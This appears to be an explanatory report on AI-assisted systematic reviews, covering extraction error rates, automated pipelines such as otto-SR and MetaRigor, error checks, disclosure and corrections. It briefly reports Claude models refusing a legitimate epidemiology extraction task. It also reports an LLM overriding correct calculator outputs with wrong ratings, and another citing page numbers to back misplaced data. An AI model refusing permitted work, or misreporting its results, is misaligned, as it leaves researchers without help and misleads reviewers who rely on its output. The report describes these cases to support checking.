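The analysis measures efficiency with the land-equivalent ratio. For each crop, researchers divide its yield in the mixed field by its yield when grown alone on the same area, then add the two results. If each crop yields 60% as much in the mixed field as it does alone, the ratio is 1.2, so growing the crops separately would take 20% more land. The analysis then estimates how much the ratio rises as the crops' growing seasons go from complete overlap (0) to complete separation (1).

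The data that people had extracted from 90 papers gave a rise of 0.290 (0.166 to 0.413). Six open-weight models then extracted the data from the same papers. When the researchers simply asked each model for the data, all six datasets showed a rise, which was statistically significant in five. Most of the estimates were too large, so the errors didn't just cancel out. The closest estimate, 0.295, may have been close largely by luck, because its confidence interval included zero and the model that produced the data, Qwen3.6-27B, had returned usable data for only 48 of the 90 papers.

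AI extraction usually gave the right direction but not a reliable size. The test was hard in some respects, because one paper could contain dozens of related measurements and the models received only text. But the researchers also made it easier by matching the AI's records to the human ones before the analysis and keeping only one AI record for each human record, so surplus records couldn't affect the result. A team doing a new review would have no human records to match. The formula also doesn't weight studies by their standard errors, so the test doesn't measure the effect of mistakes like the one in the blood pressure example.

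In a second test, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, compared their automated meta-analysis with a published one on whether messages written by LLMs are more persuasive than other messages, usually ones written by people. The automated pooled standardised mean difference was 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226), while the published estimate was 0.020. They call the results similar because the gap is less than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier work. That tolerance is too generous for many medical questions, since a treatment with an effect of 0.15 could be worth using and one with an effect of 0.02 probably wouldn't be.

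Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the search for studies. The system found five of the seven studies in the published analysis and added three others, one of which was irrelevant. But across seven effect sizes that appeared in both analyses, the correlation between the system's values and the published ones was only 0.69, so extraction or calculation probably contributed to the gap too.

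The medical evidence is even harder to interpret. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) reports that an AI system called otto-SR repeated 12 Cochrane reviews and produced some newly significant results. It also found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed, so these additional studies could explain the changes.

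Measuring the effect of extraction alone would require pooling the same trials twice, once with AI-extracted data and once with correct data. CESAR may help provide this missing evidence once it reports results. DESTinY still lists the effect of errors on review results as an open research question, along with how errors compound when a team automates several steps.

### Finding the errors that matter

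A team can look for influential errors without re-extracting every value. It can first recalculate each trial's effect and confidence interval and compare them with those in the trial report, which would expose the mistake in the first blood pressure trial. If a report gives no interval, the team can compare standard deviations across the trials. A value of 1.41 would stand out beside four values of 10 and would mean that nearly all the patients had blood pressures within about 3 mmHg of the average.

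This check also catches swapped arms, because swapping them reverses the direction of the effect. It can miss a result from the wrong time point, such as the hospital deaths in SELECT2.

Software should do these calculations, because asking an LLM to check the table is much less reliable. In the test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the swapped rows and columns and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

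Next, the team can repeat the meta-analysis, leaving out one trial at a time. Lin and Yeh include this in their automated system. For the blood pressure trials, it gives:

| Trial left out | Correct data | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 (−2.15 to 1.35) | −1.85 (−2.39 to −1.32) |
| First trial | 0.00 (−1.96 to 1.96) | 0.00 (−1.96 to 1.96) |
| Any one of the others | −0.50 (−2.46 to 1.46) | −1.89 (−2.43 to −1.35) |

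With the error, the whole benefit depends on the first trial. A large, well-run trial can properly dominate a meta-analysis, but this trial has 93% of the weight and only 20% of the patients, which is hard to explain when all five trials measured the same outcome in the same way.

Someone should then re-extract the most influential values from the trial report without seeing the existing entries. Here, they should start with the six numbers from the first trial, a fifth of the total. For rare events, the team should start with the event counts, since one patient can change the result.

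Ranking trials only by their influence can miss errors that make a trial less influential. Suppose the AI records the first trial's standard deviation of 10 as a standard error, and the software converts it to a standard deviation of 70.7. The trial then has only 0.5% of the weight, and the pooled difference is −0.01 (−1.97 to 1.95). Leaving the trial out would change almost nothing, so it would be near the bottom of the list. The team should also re-extract any trial with much less weight than expected for its size, and search again for results from eligible trials missing from the analysis.

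Leaving out one trial at a time can't expose a mistake that affects every trial in the same way. If the AI took the 6-month result from every trial, every version of the meta-analysis would be wrong by a similar amount. To find this error, someone has to compare a few entries with the protocol's definition of the outcome, including entries from trials with little influence on the result.

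## Letting AI carry out a whole review

When a team uses AI only for extraction, people still choose the trials and examine the results. Some developers now let AI screen the search results, extract data from the studies it keeps, judge their risk of bias and pass the extracted data to statistical software. The AI can finish in hours what takes a team months, and the team can rerun the process whenever new trials appear. But each step uses the previous step's output without checking it, so an early mistake can affect the conclusion without anyone noticing.

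### How errors pass from step to step

Lin and Yeh, who built the automated system meta-pipe, calculate that if each of ten steps is 95% accurate and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). They consider this too pessimistic, partly because people correct some errors and statistical software doesn't add LLM errors.

The calculation also treats all errors alike, although a trial wrongly excluded during screening is usually never recovered. If screening lets a trial of adults into a review of children, a person extracting the data would probably notice, but an AI system may fill in the table anyway. A wrong count changes the trial's effect and weight, which in turn changes the pooled confidence interval, the GRADE rating for imprecision, and the wording of the abstract.

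Xie and colleagues traced such errors in a review of clot removal after large strokes. For one trial, meta-pipe recorded that 58 treated patients had died or needed constant care after 90 days. The correct number was 36, but 58 went into the statistics and the draft article. In the same review, a general-purpose AI agent called Codex CLI found results from only one of six trials for another outcome, so it did not assess the other five for bias on that outcome and had too few trials to pool. Missing results are easier to deal with than a wrong count because readers can see the gap in the output.

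A later step can also turn a correct result into a wrong one. Xie and colleagues tested their own system, MetaRigor, with some safeguards removed. The LLM used a calculator eight times to judge imprecision. The calculator gave the right rating each time, but the LLM replaced four of the eight with wrong ones in its final answer. In one case it changed "serious" to "not serious" because the confidence interval did not include the value for no effect, and it did not account for the separate requirement for enough patients.

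### otto-SR

The best-known attempt to automate most of a review is otto-SR, described in a preprint by Christian Cao, Bobrovitz and others. According to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page by a University of British Columbia librarian, the system used GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data. Much stronger models have come out since.

The latest version of the preprint describes four tests:

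| Task | Test material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 with three standard tools | No comparison |
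| Reproducing and updating reviews | 12 Cochrane reviews, 146,276 records | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener discards. If a search returned 5,000 records, 50 of them eligible, otto-SR would miss about two eligible studies and people would miss nine. But otto-SR would keep about 100 ineligible records, twice the number of eligible ones, and people would keep almost as many. Some of those records may be eligible studies that the original reviewers missed, but a system that pooled everything it kept could still pool mostly ineligible studies.

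The bias scores use Gwet's AC2, a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.98 for RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies, and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, which covers studies of diagnostic tests. A score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of the judgements were identical, because AC2 can give partial credit for near misses and tends to be high when most studies get the same rating.

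In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It also updated the reviews, so some of the 50 extra studies it found may have been published after the original searches. In the new meta-analyses, estimates became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one, though the extra studies could account for all three changes.

The developers have toned down their claims. In the abstract of the first version, which Price (2025) reprinted in *Research Article (preprint)*, they wrote that LLMs could "autonomously" conduct reviews with "superhuman performance", and that otto-SR had reproduced and updated the 12 reviews in two days. The latest abstract omits both quoted phrases. In this version, two people verified the screening and extraction outputs behind the meta-analyses, so the changed results show what AI can do with two human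 checkers. The two days probably don't include the checking. However, the Bobrovitz preprint's lead author still used the phrase "superhuman performance" in an abstract for a conference in May 2026.

The first version also put the traditional work at about 12 work-years, which looks too high. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found simulations in which a review took 881 to 1,312 hours. At that rate, and with 1,800 working hours a year, 12 reviews would take six to nine work-years, including steps that otto-SR doesn't do.

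### Criticisms of otto-SR

Justin Clark, a researcher at Bond University, objected in a *Nature* report that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". The system didn't design the review, search for studies, assess bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark expected AI to be able to add studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but thought it would be longer before AI could produce a review from scratch. The latest version adds bias assessment but still leaves out most of the other steps.

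The human comparison group may make otto-SR look better than it is, because the graduate-level researchers in it got about 20% of the data points wrong. In Gartlehner's study within reviews, people working without AI got 11% wrong. The two studies used different items and scoring, but otto-SR's lead over experienced reviewers could be much smaller than 13 percentage points.

The answers used to score otto-SR have weaknesses too. Screening was scored against the original reviews' final decisions, so if those reviewers missed eligible studies, as some Cochrane reviewers apparently did, otto-SR was marked wrong for including them. For extraction, blinded adjudicators corrected the original reviews' data. If the adjudicators checked only the values on which otto-SR and the reviews differed, errors common to both would still count as correct. The published reviews may also have been in the models'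 training data.

Lin and Yeh add that otto-SR's evaluation used an LLM as a judge and did not report costs, but they still consider it stronger evidence than they have for their own system. According to the latest version of the otto-SR paper, two people reviewed all discrepancies, which at least partly answers the objection to the LLM judge.

Lizheng Shi, a Tulane University professor who has co-written a paper on another automated system, argues in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) that a transparent, well-documented process could itself serve as the gold standard, since people already tolerate some human error. This would avoid disputes over answer keys. But a well-documented process can still produce a wrong number, so someone would have to check a sample of its results against the trial reports.

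Another concern is that otto-SR's developers tested their own product. The librarian who wrote the UBC Wiki page spoke to the developers but couldn't assess otto-SR, having no access to it in July 2025. According to the page, it had not been released publicly as of 2026. According to slides from the National Academies, Cochrane considered otto-SR for its CESAR study and gave it 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, but chose two other tools. *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, by authors from Cochrane, makes the broader objection that private companies developed most of the available tools, while reviews of drugs and devices need to be independent of industry.

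The otto-SR team doesn't seem to have published a reply to its critics beyond the changes to the preprint. But Cao co-wrote a broader study with Lai, Sousa-Pinto and others, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, that makes a similar criticism of the field. It found that studies seldom reported safeguards that outsiders could verify.

### Three agent systems from 2026

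An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search engines and code. meta-pipe, MetaRigor and AgentSLR combine LLMs with ordinary programs, but they involve people to very different degrees.

| | What the LLM does | What ordinary programs do | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| meta-pipe | Drafts the search, screens, extracts, judges bias, writes | Check values, run the meta-analysis, copy results into the draft | Five points, including the question, screening disagreements and GRADE ratings |
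| MetaRigor | Screens, matches results to the protocol, answers questions about bias, writes | Calculate, check sources, apply fixed rules | The protocol |
| AgentSLR | Screens, finds reports with relevant data, extracts, refines the report | Search, download articles, enforce the format of records | The eligibility criteria |

Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe divides a review into ten stages and leaves five decisions to a person. The paper's text gives the last decision as interpreting the results, but its table gives it as reviewing flagged data items. In the text's version, nobody has to look at the extracted data. For screening, the same Claude model reads each record twice, and low agreement between the readings prompts a person to clarify the criteria. This check measures the model's consistency but not its accuracy.

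meta-pipe also scans the draft for 12 kinds of overclaiming, such as reporting "no difference in mortality" on the basis of two small trials. Lin and Yeh estimate that a review of five to ten studies would cost $15 to $30 in model fees. They acknowledge that its default search leaves out two databases that Cochrane requires. They also describe the human decision points as a way to build trust, because nobody has shown that they improve the results.

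Xie and colleagues, who developed a rival system, tested meta-pipe and found that it extracted only 79 of 195 trial results completely correctly. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of the Claude models it was built for, so it might do better with those.

**MetaRigor** labels every result with its study, comparison, population, outcome and time point, and keeps that label through all later steps. An LLM decides whether a result matches the protocol. A program then checks that each number has a valid source, and it does the calculations. Two different LLMs screen the records, and a third settles disagreements over full texts.

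With the same DeepSeek model, MetaRigor got 170 of the 195 results completely right and Codex CLI, which wasn't designed for systematic reviews, got 165, so MetaRigor's special design helped extraction only slightly. MetaRigor also supplied 29 wrong results. Its design helped more with judgements. MetaRigor matched human reviewers on the overall risk of bias in 20 of 32 cases, but in only six when the LLM applied some of the rules itself. The full system still identified only nine of 13 high-risk results and matched people on the overall reduction in certainty in just 55 of 100 analyses.

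A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did better on those judgements, scoring 27 of 32 and 70 of 100. But in extraction it got only 134 results right and ten wrong, so it made fewer errors than the earlier model but left out more results. A team that switched models would need to change what its checkers look for.

Xie and colleagues also ran seven reviews from extraction to the finished article. MetaRigor reported 72% of the 2,133 reference facts correctly, against 61% for Codex CLI, the next best system. This test didn't include screening, but in a separate test MetaRigor found 22 of 25 eligible studies with their related reports. If the 88% screening rate and the 87% extraction rate both held in a new review, about 77% of the results would be found and extracted correctly (0.88 × 0.87).

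MetaRigor still can't detect when several moderate concerns add up to a high risk of bias, and its imprecision rules cover only outcomes such as deaths, not measurements such as blood pressure. Xie and colleagues say researchers should independently verify its output.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tests AgentSLR on reviews of diseases such as Ebola and Zika. The reviews collect facts such as how many people each patient infects, rather than treatment effects. The test covers five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and 16,248 articles that experts had already screened.

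Extraction was the main weakness. No model had an average F1 above 0.67 for the contents of the records, although F1 was between 0.72 and 0.80 for recognising that an article contained relevant data. Six epidemiologists checked output from one model, gpt-oss-120b, and judged 77% to 83% of the fields accurate, but they thought many of the extracted records were irrelevant. Some came from earlier studies that the article only cited.

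The same model found 81% of the eligible studies when it screened abstracts and then full texts, and 92% when people screened the abstracts first. Part of that gain comes from the design of the test, because the human screeners' decisions were part of the answer key, so by definition they couldn't miss a study. The model found 89% when it skipped the abstracts and screened every full text, but the cost of converting the documents rose from about $37 to $303.

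An AgentSLR run took 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. The developers don't consider it ready to work unsupervised. Their main analysis covered only articles with free full text, about 27% of those in the original reviews, and they did not evaluate meta-analysis or the written report. They also couldn't test Claude models, which refused the task, probably because safety filters reacted to the language of epidemiology.

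Review authors are already using agents in similar ways. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI analysis of heart scans, used one agent to run the search and select records from 1,415 titles. A second agent rescreened the 1,280 that the first had rejected, and flagged 125 of them. A third assessed those 125 and a random 50 of the 1,155 that the second had excluded. This check was sensible but small. Even if none of the 50 were wrongly excluded, up to about 6% of the 1,155 could have been.

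### Living reviews

Reviewers may search for new trials every month to keep a living review up to date. This work suits automation because they repeat the same task and can test a tool against their earlier decisions. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* describes LLM screening in such a review. The LLM kept every study that the reviewers eventually included and cut the screening work for updates by about 80%. Extraction remained difficult, especially when studies reported complex details in different formats.

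Reviews labelled "living" don't always stay current. More than a year passed between the October 2023 and 2025 versions of Schmidt and colleagues' living review of extraction methods.

Frequent updating also creates work that a one-off review doesn't have:

- **Changes to the model.** The team can keep a fixed set of trials with known answers and rerun it after every model update. With 300 known values, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would show up as about 30 errors instead of 15.
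- **Trials lost in screening.** An eligible trial that the AI discards in March will be missing from every later update, so people should regularly rescreen a sample of the exclusions.
- **Retractions.** The team has to recheck the trials already in the review as well as the new ones.
- **Repeated significance tests.** Suppose a treatment has no effect and the same amount of data arrives before each of five updates. The chance that at least one update looks statistically significant is about 14%, not 5%. The team should decide in advance how to allow for this.

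A *Nature* comment, excerpted in The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, proposes that different institutions maintain databases of findings on broad themes and revise them as journals correct or retract papers. Reviewers would draw on these databases for rapid reviews. One reason for the proposal is the threat of fake papers written by AI. A shared database would save teams from repeating the same checks, but it would also pass any mistake to every review that used it.

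### An automated error or an outdated review

A slow, careful update also causes harm if doctors follow old conclusions in the meantime. Suppose 100 reviews need updating, and the new trials would change the conclusions of ten. If people take a year to update them, those ten conclusions will be wrong for a year. An AI system could correct all ten immediately, but it might introduce errors elsewhere. If each error went unnoticed for three years, it would do as much harm as three conclusions left outdated for a year. Unchecked AI would then be the better choice only if it got no more than about three more conclusions wrong per 100 reviews than people did. CESAR may provide an estimate of how many more AI gets wrong.

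The balance also depends on the treatment, because a year's delay in reporting a serious harm could be worse than a temporary error about a minor benefit. Careful readers can tell from a review's search date that newer trials may exist, but they get no similar sign when a number is wrong.

Teams can check the data and still keep most of the speed. In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, an average of 9.5 per review. If two people each spent an hour checking the extracted data from each study, an average review would need 19 hours of work. That would delay an update by days, while a traditional review takes more than a year. Checking the screening would take longer, but the team could concentrate on the studies the AI kept and a sample of those it discarded.

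In an emergency, a team could publish a provisional estimate, clearly labelled as unchecked, while people verify the data. But publishing this quickly could have spread the false ivermectin result sooner. Flemyng told The New Republic that "we don't have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out" of these tools.

Before a team publishes a routine update, people should verify any new result that would change the review's conclusion. They should also check some updates that seem to change nothing, because the AI may have missed a trial that would have changed the conclusion.

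## Reporting the use of AI and correcting mistakes after publication

Readers of a published review can't see how many of the AI's answers were wrong or how carefully anyone checked them. To judge the extraction, they need to know:

- which tool and model the team used, in which version and on what dates;
- the instructions and settings;
- which data items the AI extracted;
- who checked which values;
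- how accurate the AI was in this review, before and after checking;
- the tool's known limits.

### Cochrane's disclosure template

Cochrane's review template includes a sample statement for disclosing AI use, which Flemyng reproduced in June 2026. It adds a line on human oversight to the version that Flemyng and colleagues published in the joint position statement seven months earlier. It is written in the future tense because teams first fill it in for the protocol. In the finished review, they should report what they actually did.

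The example below is for an invented review of 20 trials of a blood pressure drug, with 20 data items per trial.

| Part of the template | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool, version, date and developer | We used Tool X 2.1 from Company Y, running Model Z (version of 4 March 2026), on 10 and 11 March 2026. |
| Purpose | The AI extracted all 400 data items: eight outcome numbers and 12 descriptive facts per trial. We didn't use it for any other step. |
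| Standard use or changes | We wrote our own instructions and refined them on three trials from outside the review. |
| Human oversight | One reviewer checked every entry against the trial report, and searched the report and its supplements whenever the AI entered "not reported". |
| Evidence that the method is sound | An independent test of the same model on drug trials found a sensitivity of 93%. |
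| Validation for this review | Two other reviewers extracted all 80 items from four randomly chosen trials without seeing the AI's answers. The AI had got six wrong. Two descriptive facts were still wrong after the check. |
| Limitations | The AI can't read graphs, so a reviewer read five values by hand. Four trials are too few to rule out a higher error rate in the other 16. |
| Further details | The supplement contains the instructions, the AI's raw output and our changes. |

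Six errors in 80 items is an error rate of 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 15% even before allowing for clustering, so the warning about the small sample is justified.

The template doesn't explicitly ask for a list of data items or an error rate, so review teams should add both. Flemyng and Lenkewitz also advise authors to discuss the possible effect of AI errors among the review's limitations, and to declare any interest in the tool or the company that owns it.

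A much weaker disclosure for the same review might be:

> We used an AI tool to help extract data. We reviewed and edited the output as needed and take full responsibility for the content.

This statement could be true whether the team checked all 400 values or only 40. In the earlier example with 28 AI errors, checking every value left about six errors, but checking only 40 would leave about 26. The statement also doesn't specify whether the AI extracted the outcome numbers or only facts such as countries and dates. Without the model's name and version, readers can't look up how the model performed in other tests.

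### How well published reviews disclose AI use

Most disclosures of AI use seem to be weak. Of the 188 reviews that Bastounis and colleagues studied, only two described in general terms what the LLM did, and only two reported their prompts. Neither pair used the LLM for extraction. The statements about checking the AI's output were nearly uniform, and Bastounis and colleagues suggest that these statements may serve partly to protect publishers from legal and ethical risk. Most of the reviews used AI only for writing, so we can learn little from this sample about how teams report AI extraction. Human extraction was also poorly reported, as 53% of the reviews didn't state whether two people had extracted the data independently.

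The studies that teams cite to justify a tool also often have gaps in their reporting. Lai and colleagues rated 229 studies that tested LLMs on review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for reporting model details and 0.12 for reporting protocol information. Researchers reported for only one of 440 tasks that they had fixed the test set before refining their instructions.

Some authors may have used an LLM without realising it. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns that commercial review software doesn't always state that it relies on one, so teams should ask the developer.

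Peer reviewers can easily overlook a poor disclosure of AI use. According to *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, a study protocol, the usual checklists don't cover the model version, the prompts or human oversight of the AI. The protocol includes a preliminary index for scoring AI disclosures. Holst and co-authors have proposed PRISMA-trAIce, a reporting checklist for reviews that use AI as a tool.

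Journals have retracted reviews over undisclosed AI use that was evident in the text. A *Retraction Note* (2026) in *Neurosurgical Review* withdrew a meta-analysis of robotic surgery for brain haemorrhage because the text showed strong signs of coming from an LLM. The authors disagreed with the retraction. *Computer-aided and computer-generated content as reasons for retraction in meta-analyses* found that 114 of 9,121 articles retracted for such content were meta-analyses. For 84% of these meta-analyses, the reasons for retraction also included paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers. Undisclosed AI extraction would be harder for editors to detect, because a table filled in by AI looks like any other.

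### Records to keep

Someone who doubts a particular number needs more than a disclosure. The team should keep the exact files the AI read, the instructions and settings, the raw output, the provenance of each value, every human change, and the final dataset with the code for the meta-analysis. For the standard deviation in the drug arm of the invented blood pressure trial, the records might contain:

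| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source file | Journal article, PDF downloaded on 2 March 2026 |
| Raw AI output | 1.41, labelled "SD" |
| Provenance | Page 6, results table, row "Mean systolic pressure", column "Drug, 12 months", footnote a |
| Human change | On 14 March 2026, the checker changed the label to "SE" because footnote a identifies the number as a standard error |
| Calculation | 1.41 × √50 = 9.97 |
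| Final dataset | 9.97 |

If the checker had overwritten the AI's answer, nobody could later count the AI's errors or tell whether the AI or a person made a particular mistake.

Flemyng and colleagues want authors to publish their inputs, outputs, datasets and code where possible and practical. Copyright will often prevent a team from posting the articles, but the team can list exactly which versions it used.

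### When nobody can repeat the extraction

Good records are especially important with a commercial tool, because the developer can withdraw it or change how it works, as Elicit did in 2025.

Without the original model, readers can still compare the saved values with the trial reports and rerun the meta-analysis from the final dataset. But they can't investigate why the AI made a mistake or how often it would repeat it. The team's accuracy measurements also don't apply to a replacement model, so the team has to test the new model before using it to update the review.

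A team that plans to update its review for years could choose an open-weight model, which it can download and keep. With the same software and settings, the model should give similar answers later, though newer models will probably be more accurate.

### Copyright and data protection

Uploading an article to an AI service gives a copy to another company, which a library subscription often doesn't allow. The NHS's *Can I upload articles to AI tools like ChatGPT or Copilot* says that staff of Britain's health service may not upload articles, even those they can legitimately read, because the NHS's copyright licence doesn't cover generative AI. Some articles under open licences are exempt. The NHS's *How does copyright affect my use of generative AI tools?* applies the same rule to titles and keywords unless the content owner gives permission, so staff may be unable to use outside AI tools for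 screening. Britain has a copyright exception for text and data mining in non-commercial research, but a team shouldn't assume that it covers uploads to an outside company.

Universities give different answers:

- The University of Waterloo's *Use of library resources with AI* rules out most library material because agreements with publishers forbid sharing it with third parties.
- Klesch, answering for Charles Darwin University in May 2026, also says "generally, no", apart from an approved tool in the library's search system.
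- The University of Newcastle's *Potential use under publisher subscription agreements* explains that some permissions exist but will probably limit use to a secure university network.
- Shank, answering for Penn State in 2025, considers uploading potentially acceptable if a legal exception applies and the tool doesn't train on the material.

An international team may face different rules for the same PDF. ISMPP's *Use of STM Content with Gen AI* says that copyright agencies and publishers license different uses, so users need to check which permissions their organisation has from publishers.

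The AI service's terms also matter. Flemyng and Lenkewitz quote some that license the company to "exploit any and all information" that users submit, and others that promise no third party will train models on it. Even with such a promise, the copyright question remains, because the upload itself may break the library's agreement. Nested Knowledge makes its users responsible for copyright compliance and warns them not to share full texts with collaborators outside the subscription unless the publisher allows it.

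Teams are safest using articles whose open licence permits this use and tools that their institution has approved for the material. Running a model on the team's own computers avoids sharing articles with an AI company, but the team should still check the licence.

Published trial reports seldom identify patients, but reviewers may also hold patient-level data or private emails from trialists. The joint statement requires authors to comply with privacy and data protection law, so they shouldn't upload this material without their institution's approval. The NHS tells staff to consult their information governance team before uploading even an internal document they wrote themselves.

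### Who answers for an error

Suppose an AI system records a standard error as a standard deviation and the checker misses it. A journal publishes the review, and a guideline then recommends the drug. Responsibility for the mistake is divided as follows:

| Who | Responsibility | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Review authors | The whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the results | How accurate the extraction has to be |
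| Tool developer | Being open about the tool's tests and limits, and monitoring it | Whether the developer must warn past users about a fault |
| Journal | Correcting or retracting an unreliable review | Whether editors should check any extracted values |
| Guideline body | Its own recommendation | Who should tell it about a correction |

Under the joint statement, authors can't excuse a wrong number by blaming the AI. Thomas and Hair explain that, under RAISE, developers should be transparent about when their tools work best and keep monitoring them. These are recommendations, so a developer's legal liability would depend on its contract and local law.

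Holding authors responsible is reasonable because they choose the tool and can check its output. But a developer may learn of a fault first. If an update makes a tool confuse standard errors with standard deviations, the developer may know who used it that month, while the authors have no reason to suspect a problem. The joint statement doesn't require the developer to tell the authors or specify how long authors must keep their records.

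### From a discovered error to a correction

No journal seems to have publicly traced a correction to AI extraction yet, but journals have dealt with the same mistakes before. NutraIngredients' *‘Common error’ behind retractions of blood pressure supplementation papers* (2020) reports that the *Journal of Human Hypertension* retracted two meta-analyses that used standard errors in place of standard deviations. The first contained this mistake for one study and had numerous other inconsistencies. The second contained it for two trials, which, according to the retraction notice, "seriously affected the overall effect".

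A statistician's blog post about one of these retractions, *standard deviation standard error whatever* (2020), describes a similar problem in a consulting case. The statistician saw immediately that the standard errors were too small, but took a couple of hours to work out that someone had divided by the square root of the population size instead of the sample size. A record of the calculation would have made the mistake much quicker to find.

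Journals sometimes correct errors in a paper without retracting it. GMJ News' *Correcting the Record* (2026) reports on extraction and classification errors in a *BMJ* meta-analysis. The meta-analysis compared randomised trials with studies that use existing patient data to imitate a trial. The correction removed one comparison and revised several effect estimates.

Suppose a reader of the invented meta-analysis of five blood pressure trials notices that one trial has a standard deviation of 1.41. The authors should then:

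1. Check the trial report and their records. They find that the AI labelled a standard error "SD" and the checker accepted it.
2. Look for the same mistake in every other standard deviation the tool extracted.
3. Recalculate the results. The apparent benefit disappears, so the authors must also revise the certainty rating, the abstract and the conclusion.
4. Send the journal both sets of results and an explanation of the error.
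5. Publish the corrected dataset with a list of changes, and keep the old version available.

The editors then decide whether to correct or retract the review. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine significant impact* cites advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics that editors should retract a review if they no longer have confidence in its results and conclusions because of retracted or corrected trials. The same test would make sense for extraction errors.

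Cochrane's guidance also points out that a change can matter clinically when expressed in absolute terms. In the earlier example of five trials, swapping the arms of one trial changed the risk ratio for death from 0.75 to 0.84. If 20% of untreated patients die, the correct result means doctors must treat 20 patients to prevent one death, whereas the erroneous result puts the number at about 31.

Guideline authors may not see a notice in a journal, so the review's authors should search for guidelines that cite the review and write to the organisations behind them. A useful message is short:

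> Our review reported that the drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 1.85 mmHg (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 2.39). This was wrong because we entered a standard error as a standard deviation. The correct estimate is a reduction of 0.40 mmHg, with an interval from a 2.15 mmHg reduction to a 1.35 mmHg increase. The review no longer shows that the drug lowers blood pressure. Please check whether your recommendation relies on this result.

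Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* describes Cochrane's system for identifying its published reviews whose conclusions draw on trials that journals later retracted, so that it can assess the effect and inform readers quickly. Unlike a retraction, an extraction error comes with no public notice, so it stays hidden until somebody checks the number.

The authors should also report the mistake to the tool's developer, who can warn other teams that used the tool on the same trial, since their tables may contain the same incorrect value of 1.41.
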